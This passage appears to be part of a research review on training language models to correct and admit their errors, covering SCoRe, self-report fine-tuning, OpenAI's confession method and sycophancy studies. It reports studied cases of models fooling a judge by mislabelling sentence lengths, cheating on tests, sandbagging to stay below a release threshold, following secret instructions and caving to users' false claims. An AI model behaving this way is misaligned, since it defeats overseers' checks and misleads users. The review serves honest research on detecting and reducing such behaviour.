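The average blind spot fell by 76%, but part of that fall is misleading. On two of the three datasets, the model also became worse at correcting users' errors, which narrows the gap between how well it corrects users' errors and how well it corrects errors in its own answers. If it had remained as accurate on users' errors, its blind spots on those two datasets would have been about 22% and 44% instead of 9% and 35%. Most of the improvement is still real, since the model corrected far more errors in its own answers on all three datasets.

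The losses may come from training a model on text unlike its own. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), Qwen3-4B's accuracy on school problems fell from 92.5% to 83.1% after training on the solutions supplied with the dataset, but rose to 94.6% when the model trained instead on solutions it had written itself. Tsui's examples came from other models, but Tsui didn't test whether that caused the losses.

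A length limit excluded most of the long mathematical traces, so more than 98% of the examples weren't mathematical. The model still improved at correcting mathematical errors, so it must have learned something more general, such as a habit of reconsidering. Tsui also ran a control without the error-correction content and concluded that this content accounts for a large share of the improvement. But the control was imperfect, because its solutions still ruled out wrong options in multiple-choice questions, which is a form of trial and correction.

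DeepSeek trained a model of the same size, built from the same base, on a much larger set of about 600,000 reasoning traces. Its average blind spot is 21%, only slightly below the 22% for Tsui's model, although it is much better at the mathematics. If a shortage of corrections in post-training caused the blind spot, a few thousand examples were enough to remove most of it.

But all the errors in these tests were planted, and Tsui doesn't report how the fine-tuned model handled its own.

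### Artificial mistakes and real ones

Wu and colleagues borrowed their method from work on self-driving cars. Developers had randomly shifted a car's simulated camera view and trained the driving program to steer back into its lane, which gave it the practice at recovery that Ross's kart driver lacked. Wu and colleagues tried the same approach with three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles.

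A fifth of the worked solutions contained one to four inserted wrong steps. In one example, the sum of 9,872 and 86,380 is given as 106,252 because of an extra carried 1. The next line reads "Ah! I made a mistake", and the one after gives the correct sum, 96,252. The wrong steps were masked so that the models wouldn't learn to write them.

These models scored less than 5 points higher on multiplication than models trained on flawless solutions. On Sudoku, the Qwen and Llama models scored about 10 points higher, and the Gemma model scored no higher.

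To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after a mistake and had the models continue. Some of the mistakes were artificial, and others came from the models trained on flawless solutions. In multiplication, Qwen recognized all of the artificial mistakes and corrected 99% of them, but it recognized 78% of the real ones and corrected 40%. In Sudoku, it recognized 94% of the artificial mistakes but 8% of the real ones.

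Models sometimes generated an admission of error and then repeated the error. Qwen did this in a quarter of the multiplication cases where it failed to correct a real error. Sampling its words more randomly didn't help, which suggests that the model still assigned the wrong step the highest probability.

Wu and colleagues conclude that artificial errors differ too much from a model's own. Their error generator could reproduce at least 95% of the models' real multiplication errors exactly, so the difference must lie in where the errors occur. If a model gets 95 out of 100 additions right, a mistake inserted at random will usually land on one of those 95, and the model can correct it by writing what it would have written anyway. Its own mistakes all fall among the other five, so training on random mistakes gives it little practice on the additions it gets wrong.

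This also limits what Tsui's result can show, since the fine-tuned Llama may have learned to start corrections without getting any better at the problems it gets wrong by itself. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in the same Llama model. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write replies that begin off topic, admit it ("Wait, that's not right...") and then answer the question. They fine-tuned Llama on data with varying proportions of these replies, then altered its activations to push it off topic. With a higher proportion, Llama stopped and tried again more often, but its new attempts were no more likely to improve on the first. The researchers caution that they tried only one training recipe.

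Training a model on corrections of its own errors doesn't always teach it to recover from them either. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested this with wrong solutions from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.6 Sol located an error in each solution, a teacher model that could see the right solution wrote a correction, and the researchers kept the corrections that passed a check. Training on these made similar corrections more probable, but it didn't reliably help the models recover from errors. This was a small pilot with 20 to 25 test questions per model, and the models already got 86% to 92% right before this training, so there was little room to improve.

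### Imitation makes models edit too little

An earlier Google DeepMind experiment had shown both the difficulty and a way around it. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve mathematics problems, then told it that its solution might contain an error, which it should correct. This is prompted self-correction, but because the instruction was the same whether the first answer was right or wrong, the model had to judge for itself whether to change anything.

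Kumar and colleagues compared several kinds of training. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
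| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe (reinforcement learning) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Before this training, the model changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right when it reviewed its work. Training it only on successful revisions made this slightly worse, because every example showed a first answer that needed changing. Adding examples in which both the first and second answers were right helped the model keep more of its right answers, but it also corrected fewer wrong ones. In the last imitation run, a second attempt never changed whether the answer was right.

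Kumar and colleagues measured how much text changed between attempts and found that models trained to imitate revisions often made no edits. A model can match most of a revision by copying the first answer, so it can learn just to copy.

The models also had the problem that Wu and colleagues later found. After imitation training, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs in a programming test, up from 47.3%. But when it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points from the first attempt to the second.

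### Practice on the model's own mistakes

Reinforcement learning solves the problem of unfamiliar errors because the model practices on the mistakes it currently makes. But it doesn't automatically teach revision, since a model rewarded for a correct second answer can improve its first answer and then leave it alone. This happened when Kumar and colleagues tried ordinary reinforcement learning. Both answers became more accurate, but the difference between them didn't grow.

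Their method, SCoRe, makes that shortcut less attractive in two stages:

1. In the first stage, the model earns a reward only for its second answer, and a penalty keeps its first answer close to what the original model would have written. It can therefore earn more only by revising.
2. In the second stage, the model earns a reward for both answers, plus a bonus for progress between them.

Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Leaving out a small penalty for straying from the original model, the total reward in the second stage is

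*r*₁ + *r*₂ + α(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

where α is ideally greater than 1. These are the rewards if α is 2, a value chosen here for illustration.

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |

When α is greater than 1, this scheme gives a higher reward for a wrong answer followed by a right one than for two right answers, so a model could increase its reward by deliberately getting the first answer wrong. There is little sign that this happened. First-attempt accuracy on mathematics was 60.0% with or without the bonus, and on programming it fell only from 53.7% to 52.4% with the bonus.

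SCoRe's second answers in mathematics were 4.4 points more accurate than its first. The gain fell to 2.6 points without the bonus. It fell to 2.2 points without the first stage, or when Kumar and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning in the second stage with imitation of successful attempts.

In mathematics, the model mostly learned when to leave an answer alone. Revision lowered its accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of these, 14.4 came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. The trained model still corrected only 14.5% of its wrong first answers. A shortage of corrections in web text doesn't explain why the model changed so many right answers to wrong ones before training. In programming, where revision raised accuracy by 12.2 points, most of the improvement came from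 correcting more wrong answers.

Later results mostly support the view that reinforcement learning teaches revision better than fine-tuning does. Petrova and Vejsiu cite S²R, a 2025 method in which reinforcement learning rather than fine-tuning made self-correction usable. *ReForm* (2025) trained a model to translate mathematics into a formal language and revise its translations. After fine-tuning, the model stopped after a single round in 86.3% of cases. Reinforcement learning markedly changed that pattern, and the model put more work into difficult problems.

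The clearest comparison comes from image generation. In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model drew a picture from a description, then had three rounds to fix it. Those rounds added 2 points to its score after fine-tuning and 11 after reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the share of edits that succeeded rose from 11% to 38%, and the share of correct images that the model damaged fell from 20% to 10%. But a probe showed that the model's internal signal of whether an image was correct had barely changed, so the model seems to have become better at choosing repairs, not at noticing errors.

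### Fine-tuning that improves the model's judgment

Yang and Jia found nearly the reverse when they fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B to retract wrong answers about politicians' birthplaces and celebrities' children. They added "is the correct answer" to the model's right answers and "is not the correct answer" to its wrong ones, then trained the model on the result.

| Questions | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
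|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplaces and professions | 26% | 85% | 90% | 78% |
| Celebrities' children | 15% | 90% | 77% | 90% |

These are large gains. But since about half of the test answers were right, the figures also imply that the model retracted about 24% of its right answers on the first set, up from 3%.

Some of the improvement on the first set may come just from making the model continue, since adding "is" after its answers had also helped there. Adding "is" hadn't helped on the celebrity questions, so the rise from 15% to 90% on those is better evidence that the model learned to judge its answers.

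Yang and Jia applied their original belief probe to the fine-tuned model and found that its momentary belief now matched the facts more closely. Its beliefs still affected whether it retracted an answer. When they steered the model towards treating its answers as false, it retracted all of the wrong ones and nearly all of the right ones. When they steered it towards treating its answers as true on the birthplace questions, the share of wrong answers it retracted fell from 85% to 28%. They conclude that fine-tuning works mainly by making the model's beliefs more accurate, rather than just teaching it what a retraction sounds like.

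This fits the momentary-belief account better than a simple shortage of concessions. The examples gave an accurate verdict on each answer, including the right ones. A useful control would be to retrain the model with the verdicts shuffled, which should work nearly as well if seeing many retractions is enough. Yang and Jia also tested the model only on the kinds of question it had trained on, so it may have learned to check birthplaces without becoming more likely to question its answers in general.

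In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang and colleagues also found that changing the format of the fine-tuning data could make models better at both keeping correct answers and correcting wrong ones. Prompts had improved one ability at the expense of the other.

### How reward multiplies a rare habit

Reinforcement learning can make corrections common even if they were very rare in the starting model. In a simplified version, a model attempts the same problem many times, discards the wrong solutions and learns to reproduce the mixture that remains. If attempts that include a correction succeed at rate *a* and those that don't succeed at rate *b*, each round multiplies the odds of a correction by *a*/*b*.

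Suppose *a* is 60% and *b* is 40%, so the odds grow by half each round. If one attempt in 1,000 includes a correction at the start, about half will include one after 17 rounds. If only one in a million does, reaching half takes 34 rounds, which is twice as many even though corrections were a thousand times rarer at the start.

The calculation assumes that the model makes enough attempts for rare habits to appear. If a habit appears once in a million attempts, a round of 10,000 attempts has only a 1% chance of including it, and training can't reward a habit that doesn't appear. Gandhi and colleagues suspected this problem in Llama.

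Models also correct themselves less often if doing so doesn't increase their reward. *SRPO* (2025) reports little checking early in reinforcement learning and more reflection, correction and backtracking later. But backtracking declined in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), which rewarded shorter answers. *REA-RL* (2025) found that a length reward sharply reduced reflective words on easy problems but not on hard ones, where the model still needed them to reach the right answer.

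The choice of training problems also affects how often a model uses words that signal self-checking. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), the starting model already used words such as "recheck" and "recalculate". Training on a single problem made these words more common, while training on about 1,200 problems made them slightly less common.

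Using more correction markers, such as "Wait", doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. When the researchers replaced a small number of a base model's words with the trained version's choices, the base model became almost as accurate as the trained version. Inserting "Wait" more often by fixed rules didn't have that effect. The trained model had apparently learned where to reconsider, along with many other word choices unrelated to reflection.

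The same study suggests that reinforcement learning mostly made models succeed more often on problems they could already sometimes solve. With few attempts at each competition problem, one base model solved 10% and its trained version solved 20%. With the largest number of attempts, both solved about 61%.

Higher accuracy after reinforcement learning also doesn't show that a model corrects itself better. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training. More accurate first answers added 4.6 and 7.7 points to the models' accuracy, while later reflections added only 0.3 and 0.1. Little of the gain therefore came from retracting an answer the model had already reached. This doesn't show that correction is useless, because the larger figures include corrections made before the first answer.

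These results leave the scarcity hypothesis a smaller role. The web needs to supply only enough corrections for reinforcement learning to find and reward, and a few thousand curated examples can make up for a shortage. After that, how often a model corrects itself depends much more on what developers reward. The failures of imitation also suggest that a lack of practice on the model's own mistakes matters more than a lack of people's admissions on the web.

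### From hidden reasoning to the visible answer

Learning to correct mistakes while reasoning doesn't ensure that a model will correct them elsewhere. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3's developers fine-tuned its models to work both with and without visible thinking steps, but the blind spot remained when thinking was off. Tsui suggests that the formatting that selects the mode makes the model behave almost like two different models.

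A model has a mistake to concede only when its wrong answer is already in the conversation. If it fixes the error in its reasoning before it answers, the user never sees it. SCoRe rewards the model for a correct second answer but not for saying that the first was wrong. In one example from Kumar and colleagues, the model first gives a remainder as 1 and then as 3. Its second solution repeats the working with the mistake fixed and never mentions the earlier answer.

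In the simplified calculation, an admission that doesn't affect the final answer leaves *a* and *b* equal, so training doesn't make admissions more common. A reward for brevity would make them rarer. Reinforcement learning that rewards right answers could therefore make a model very good at correcting its mistakes without making it more likely to admit them.

Tsui's experiment could help settle whether models that get better at correcting mistakes also get better at admitting them. The grading model was told to judge whether each reply admitted the mistake, but the published tables count only correct final answers. Comparing those judgments before and after training on the 5,306 examples would show whether Llama had also learned to say it was wrong.

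## Training models to admit mistakes to people

Rewarding right answers may not teach a model to tell users about its mistakes, so some researchers have trained models directly to admit them, always in post-training.

### Asking whether the last answer was true

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. They call this self-report fine-tuning. They built 770 short conversations from 385 high-school questions in 12 subjects, using each question once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

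In one pair of conversations, the user asks for the term for cell death caused by injury or disease. The assistant correctly answers necrosis in the first conversation, but in the second it answers apoptosis, the body's orderly way of disposing of cells. The user then asks, "Were you telling the truth in your previous response?" The assistant says yes in the first conversation and no in the second.

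Each question appears with both a right and a wrong answer, so the model must use the answer itself to decide between yes and no. If every example contained a mistake, the model could learn to say no every time without considering the answer. If some questions came only with wrong answers, it could learn to admit mistakes whenever those topics came up.

GPT-4.1 apparently judged such answers correctly 99% of the time even before this training, so it could already admit a simple factual error when asked. The training's effect extended surprisingly far beyond such errors. Li and colleagues gave the model long tasks with an extra instruction that it was told to keep secret, then asked whether it had one. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted it, while the trained model nearly always did and claimed to have a secret instruction in at most 1% of the cases where it had none. Its F1 score, the harmonic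 mean of precision and recall, rose from 0 to 0.98.

Despite its admissions, the trained model carried out its secret instructions about as often as before. Its honesty also depended on how the question was worded. F1 was above 0.8 when the researchers asked about compliance with guidelines, but only 0.32 and 0.55 on two questions about harm. Li and colleagues suspect that earlier training makes models avoid calling themselves harmful, though some of the secret instructions weren't obviously harmful.

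The training also taught the model to make mistakes, because it learned to produce the false answers as well as the admissions. On new questions it answered falsely 39% of the time. When a user asked for the opposite of a developer's instruction, the model's compliance with the developer fell from 72% to 61%. This complicates the main result because the secret instructions came with an order not to reveal them, so a more disobedient model would reveal more. Li and colleagues doubt that disobedience explains the whole effect, but they call for tests in which the model can be honest without disobeying.

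One possible remedy is to mask the false answers, as Wu and colleagues did with their artificial errors. When Li and colleagues tried this, admissions fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and the model no longer revealed what any of its instructions were. Telling the model during training to answer falsely, which made the errors more like its own, partly restored the effect.

A further experiment used very hard questions to which GPT-4.1 kept giving the same wrong answer, presumably because it believed that answer. When the training admissions matched the facts, the spread to secret instructions mostly disappeared. Much of it returned when the admissions instead matched the model's belief, so that the assistant said its wrong answer was correct. Reversing a random tenth of the original yes-or-no replies also weakened the spread.

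A shortage of concessions alone doesn't easily explain these results, because the number of admissions hardly changed from one version to another. The versions differed in whether the admissions matched the model's own judgment. The results also suggest that training a model to disown statements it represents as true is risky, because it may learn to say "I was wrong" whether or not it judges that it was.

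Developers can avoid the side effects by keeping the trained copy away from users. Li and colleagues had the trained copy answer questions about tasks that ordinary GPT-4.1 had carried out, and its F1 score on the main question was still 0.90. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a LoRA adapter to do the honest reporting, and the adapter stays off while the main model works, so it can't affect that work. Both methods help auditors, but users still talk to a model without the training.

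### A separate reward for confessing

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning method. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, it receives a system message requesting a report. In the report, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats on a task and then confesses keeps any reward it got by cheating.

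Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why this should favor honesty. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. Cheating earns more reward on average. Suppose a denial would also fool the judge of the model's report half the time. The model still does better by confessing if the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time. Barak and colleagues expect the judge to be easy to convince, because the model can show exactly how it fooled the tests. The judge then has only one specific claim to check, instead of searching the answer for anything that might be wrong.

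The table extends their example by assuming that the judge accepts honest reports 90% of the time and that each reward is worth 1.

| What the model does | Average task reward | Average report reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly and reports honestly | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Cheats and denies it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Cheats and confesses | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

A model that cheats scores higher if it confesses than if it denies cheating, as the argument requires. But cheating and confessing also scores 0.4 higher than an honest attempt, the same advantage cheating had before confessions were introduced. OpenAI accepts that the method reveals bad behavior without preventing it.

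OpenAI tested the argument with a judge that was bad at counting. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which fooled the judge. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting failed answers. The same judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate, and the model eventually confessed to nearly all of its failures.

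Across several tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess was 4.4%. OpenAI defines this as a share of all cases, not just those where the model misbehaved. The model therefore left about 9% of its failures unconfessed if it misbehaved in half of the cases, or 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

The 2026 follow-up compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, it became much more likely to say that it had broken an instruction and less likely to say only that it was unsure. Results varied between kinds of failure, and confessions seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't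 say that it did so to stay below a score that would have prevented its release.

Almost all of the failures to confess in OpenAI's original experiments came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't recognized its mistake. A chatbot that has learned that Hillary Clinton was born in New York likewise has no evidence of an error to report. The judge works without an answer key and may also miss the error, so it could reward a confident report that the answer was accurate. Confessions are therefore a more promising remedy for concealed cheating than for the factual errors that chatbots defend in conversation.

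Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may confess honestly to everything it is asked about and still miss a kind of failure that nobody thought to ask about. Its written reasoning might reveal such a failure. In a first comparison, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the reasoning, though many of the tests measured the influence of a hint or bias, which isn't really something to confess. The confession also goes to whoever requested it, so a developer would still have to pass it on to the user.

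### Training a model not to give in

Other researchers have tried to stop models from conceding when the user is wrong. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that Google's PaLM models would agree with a user about plainly wrong sums, even ones they could otherwise identify as wrong. Fine-tuning on generated examples reduced this, and worked best after the researchers removed examples whose claims the model couldn't judge. That fits Li and colleagues' result on belief, because a model that can't tell whether a claim is true can learn only a habit of agreeing or disagreeing.

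*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) adjusted only the parts of a model most responsible for sycophancy. Afterward, the model apologized 18% of the time when questioned, down from 100%. This figure alone doesn't show whether the model's judgment improved or it became more stubborn.

In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models stubbornly keep a wrong answer when a user suggests the right one. They took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and added a user's suggestion of the right answer, followed by "I am not sure". The table compares the results for Qwen2.5-7B with its accuracy when users suggested something false.

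| Method | Right despite a false suggestion | Accepts a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reason step by step | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic data | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART (their method) | 50.3% | 79.6% |

After fine-tuning on synthetic data, the model resisted more false suggestions but accepted fewer than half of the correct ones. Two other models accepted only 35% and 27% of them. Beigi and colleagues don't report how often the models accepted correct suggestions before fine-tuning, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The step-by-step prompt is the closest baseline because it doesn't change the model's weights.

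SMART did best on both measures. It rewards the final answer and also rewards each reasoning step for reducing uncertainty about the right answer. So models can learn to resist false suggestions without becoming less willing to accept valid ones, at least in models of this size.

Ma and colleagues did measure models before and after training, using four small models and four datasets for each. The large loss on their fact-checking dataset was one of several losses. Training a model to stand firm made it capitulate less in 12 of the 16 combinations. In nine of those 12, the model also corrected fewer of its errors when it saw good evidence, in at least one of two ways of presenting that evidence. The other four combinations all involved Qwen3-8B, which seldom gave in before the training and did so more often afterward.

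Examples of accepting good evidence partly offset the loss. When Ma and colleagues added them to examples of standing firm, both behaviors improved in nine of the 16 combinations. Giving in and accepting evidence seem hard to separate because they depend on many of the same neurons. On one dataset, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to giving in were also among the 50 that contributed most to accepting evidence. In small models, training against capitulation often increases doubling down, and adding training examples in which the user is right reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

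### What developers' guidelines ask for

AI companies also publish descriptions of how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes a passage on owning mistakes. The constitution applies to the company's general-access models, though some specialized models don't fully fit it. Anthropic says it directly shapes Claude's behavior in training, but that Claude may not always live up to it.

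In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) lists mistakes in carrying out a task, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine, among the risks its assistant should reduce. The remedies in that passage mostly apply before anyone has found a mistake. They include trying to avoid errors, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions.

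Neither company seems to have published a test of whether such wording makes a model admit more of its errors. One could train two copies of a model, with and without the passage on mistakes, and compare the recall and precision of their concessions. The effect may not be large, since the model that learned a charter for trading ships kept endorsing the charter even after a few contrary examples had led the model to break its rules.

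### Apologies that people reward

Training on users' preferences could make a model better at apologizing without making it better at correcting its errors. Ashktorab and colleagues asked participants to choose between three chatbot apologies: a bare "I'm sorry", one that explained the error and one that expressed sympathy. The chatbot had given a reservation time in the wrong time zone, invented a citation, or offered career advice based on a gender stereotype. Participants preferred the explanation for the reservation error and sympathy for the biased advice. They had no statistically reliable preference for the invented citation.

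Because the repair never varied, a developer who used these choices as preference data would train only the model's manner. The explanations might not be true, since the researchers had written them and participants couldn't check whether a time-zone slip had really caused the error. A model trained on such choices could learn to give a plausible cause for any mistake, even when it had no access to the real one.

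Similar problems could arise if developers rewarded a model for bringing users back. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, analyzed 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT logs of 36 undergraduates from December 2022 to January 2024. Apologies from ChatGPT predicted heavier use the following week more strongly than anything else they counted, with a coefficient of 30.75. The next strongest predictor, questions about applying a theory, had a coefficient of 17.52. In a separate analysis, apologies didn't significantly predict how long students kept using ChatGPT.

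Ammari and colleagues attribute the result to "repair gratification", the satisfaction of having a failed exchange put right. In one of the conversations that fit this description, ChatGPT marked three statements about automata as true but gave the total as two. When a student pointed this out, ChatGPT apologized and corrected the total, and the student thanked it.

But Ammari and colleagues acknowledge that their coefficient can't separate apologies that came with a correction from those that didn't. In a debugging conversation of 91 turns, ChatGPT apologized in 15 of them without producing a working fix, and the student gave up. In another conversation, a student insisted on a wrong answer to a statistics question until ChatGPT had reversed itself three times and settled on the student's choice.

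A simpler explanation may also be that students who bring many hard problems to ChatGPT meet more errors, object to more of them and receive more apologies, and may well return the next week anyway. The logs don't show that apologies cause anyone to return. If developers rewarded apologies or return visits, they would need to check separately whether the model had corrected the error.

### A balanced set of examples

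A developer could teach admissions without teaching new errors by using the model's own mistakes. The developer would ask each question several times and keep those that the model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes gets wrong. Each question could then appear in the training data with a correct answer and with a wrong one, as in self-report fine-tuning, but neither answer would be planted. The developer would mask the first answer so that the model isn't trained to produce it. Li and colleagues got poor results from masking errors, but those errors weren't the model's own, and nobody seems to have tested masking with errors that are.

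The model should also be able to recognize that the wrong answers used in training are wrong, and Yang and Jia's verification questions could show whether it can. If it can't recognize an error, teaching it to express uncertainty would be more honest than teaching it to admit a mistake.

Each answer would then appear with every kind of follow-up.

| What follows the answer | Reply if the answer was right | Reply if the answer was wrong |
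|---|---|---|
| No objection | Carry on | Identify the error and correct it |
| "Are you sure?" | Confirm the answer and give a reason | Identify the error and correct it |
| A bad argument against it | Explain the flaw and keep the answer | Reject the argument but correct the real error |
| A sound objection to one supporting reason | Drop the reason and keep the answer | Drop the reason and correct the answer |
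| Good evidence for the right answer | Confirm the answer | Accept the evidence and correct the answer |

A set of 1,000 questions, with two answers to each question and five follow-ups to each answer, would make 10,000 conversations. The first answer would be right in half of them. Some corrections should only retract the answer, because a model may know its answer is wrong without knowing the right one, and it shouldn't invent one. Some should also leave out "sorry", so that the model doesn't learn to treat an apology as a correction.

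If "Are you sure?" follows right and wrong answers equally often in training, the model learns that the question carries no information, though in real conversations it probably carries some. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and users question 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. A questioned answer then has a 43% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% for answers overall. The model should be less confident in that answer, though it is still more likely right than wrong. Developers could estimate these rates from real conversations and weight the training examples to match. But the further they moved from an even balance, the more training could reward the model for conceding whether or not it was wrong.

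### Tests for each way the training could fail

A simple score for judgment is the share of wrong answers a model concedes minus the share of right answers it concedes. A model that always concedes or never concedes scores zero. A model that concedes 70% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones scores 60 points. Unlike precision, this score doesn't change just because a test contains more errors.

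The score doesn't cover everything that can go wrong, so a full evaluation would compare the model before and after training on several tests.

| Possible failure | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learned to make errors | New questions with no follow-up | Accuracy falls |
| It apologizes by reflex | The same objection after right and wrong answers | It apologizes or concedes about equally often after both |
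| It has become stubborn | Good evidence after a wrong answer | It corrects fewer errors |
| Its admissions change nothing | A later question that depends on the corrected fact | The old error returns |
| It has become disobedient | Conflicting instructions unrelated to honesty | It follows fewer of the developer's instructions |

Tests should present evidence both as a reference note and as the user's own claim. All four models that Ma and colleagues tested corrected fewer errors, on average, when the same note was presented as the user's opinion. Llama-3.1-8B's average correction rate, for example, fell from 61% to 54%. Tests should also vary how much the model can write before giving its final answer, because Lee found in *Room to Reconsider* that this affects the trade-off between correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones.

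A model can admit a mistake and still act on it later, so a test for empty admissions has to check the answers that follow the apology. Suppose a chatbot apologizes for giving the time of a restaurant booking in the wrong time zone and states the correct time. A few turns later, the user asks when to leave home. If the chatbot works from the old time, the user could miss the booking.
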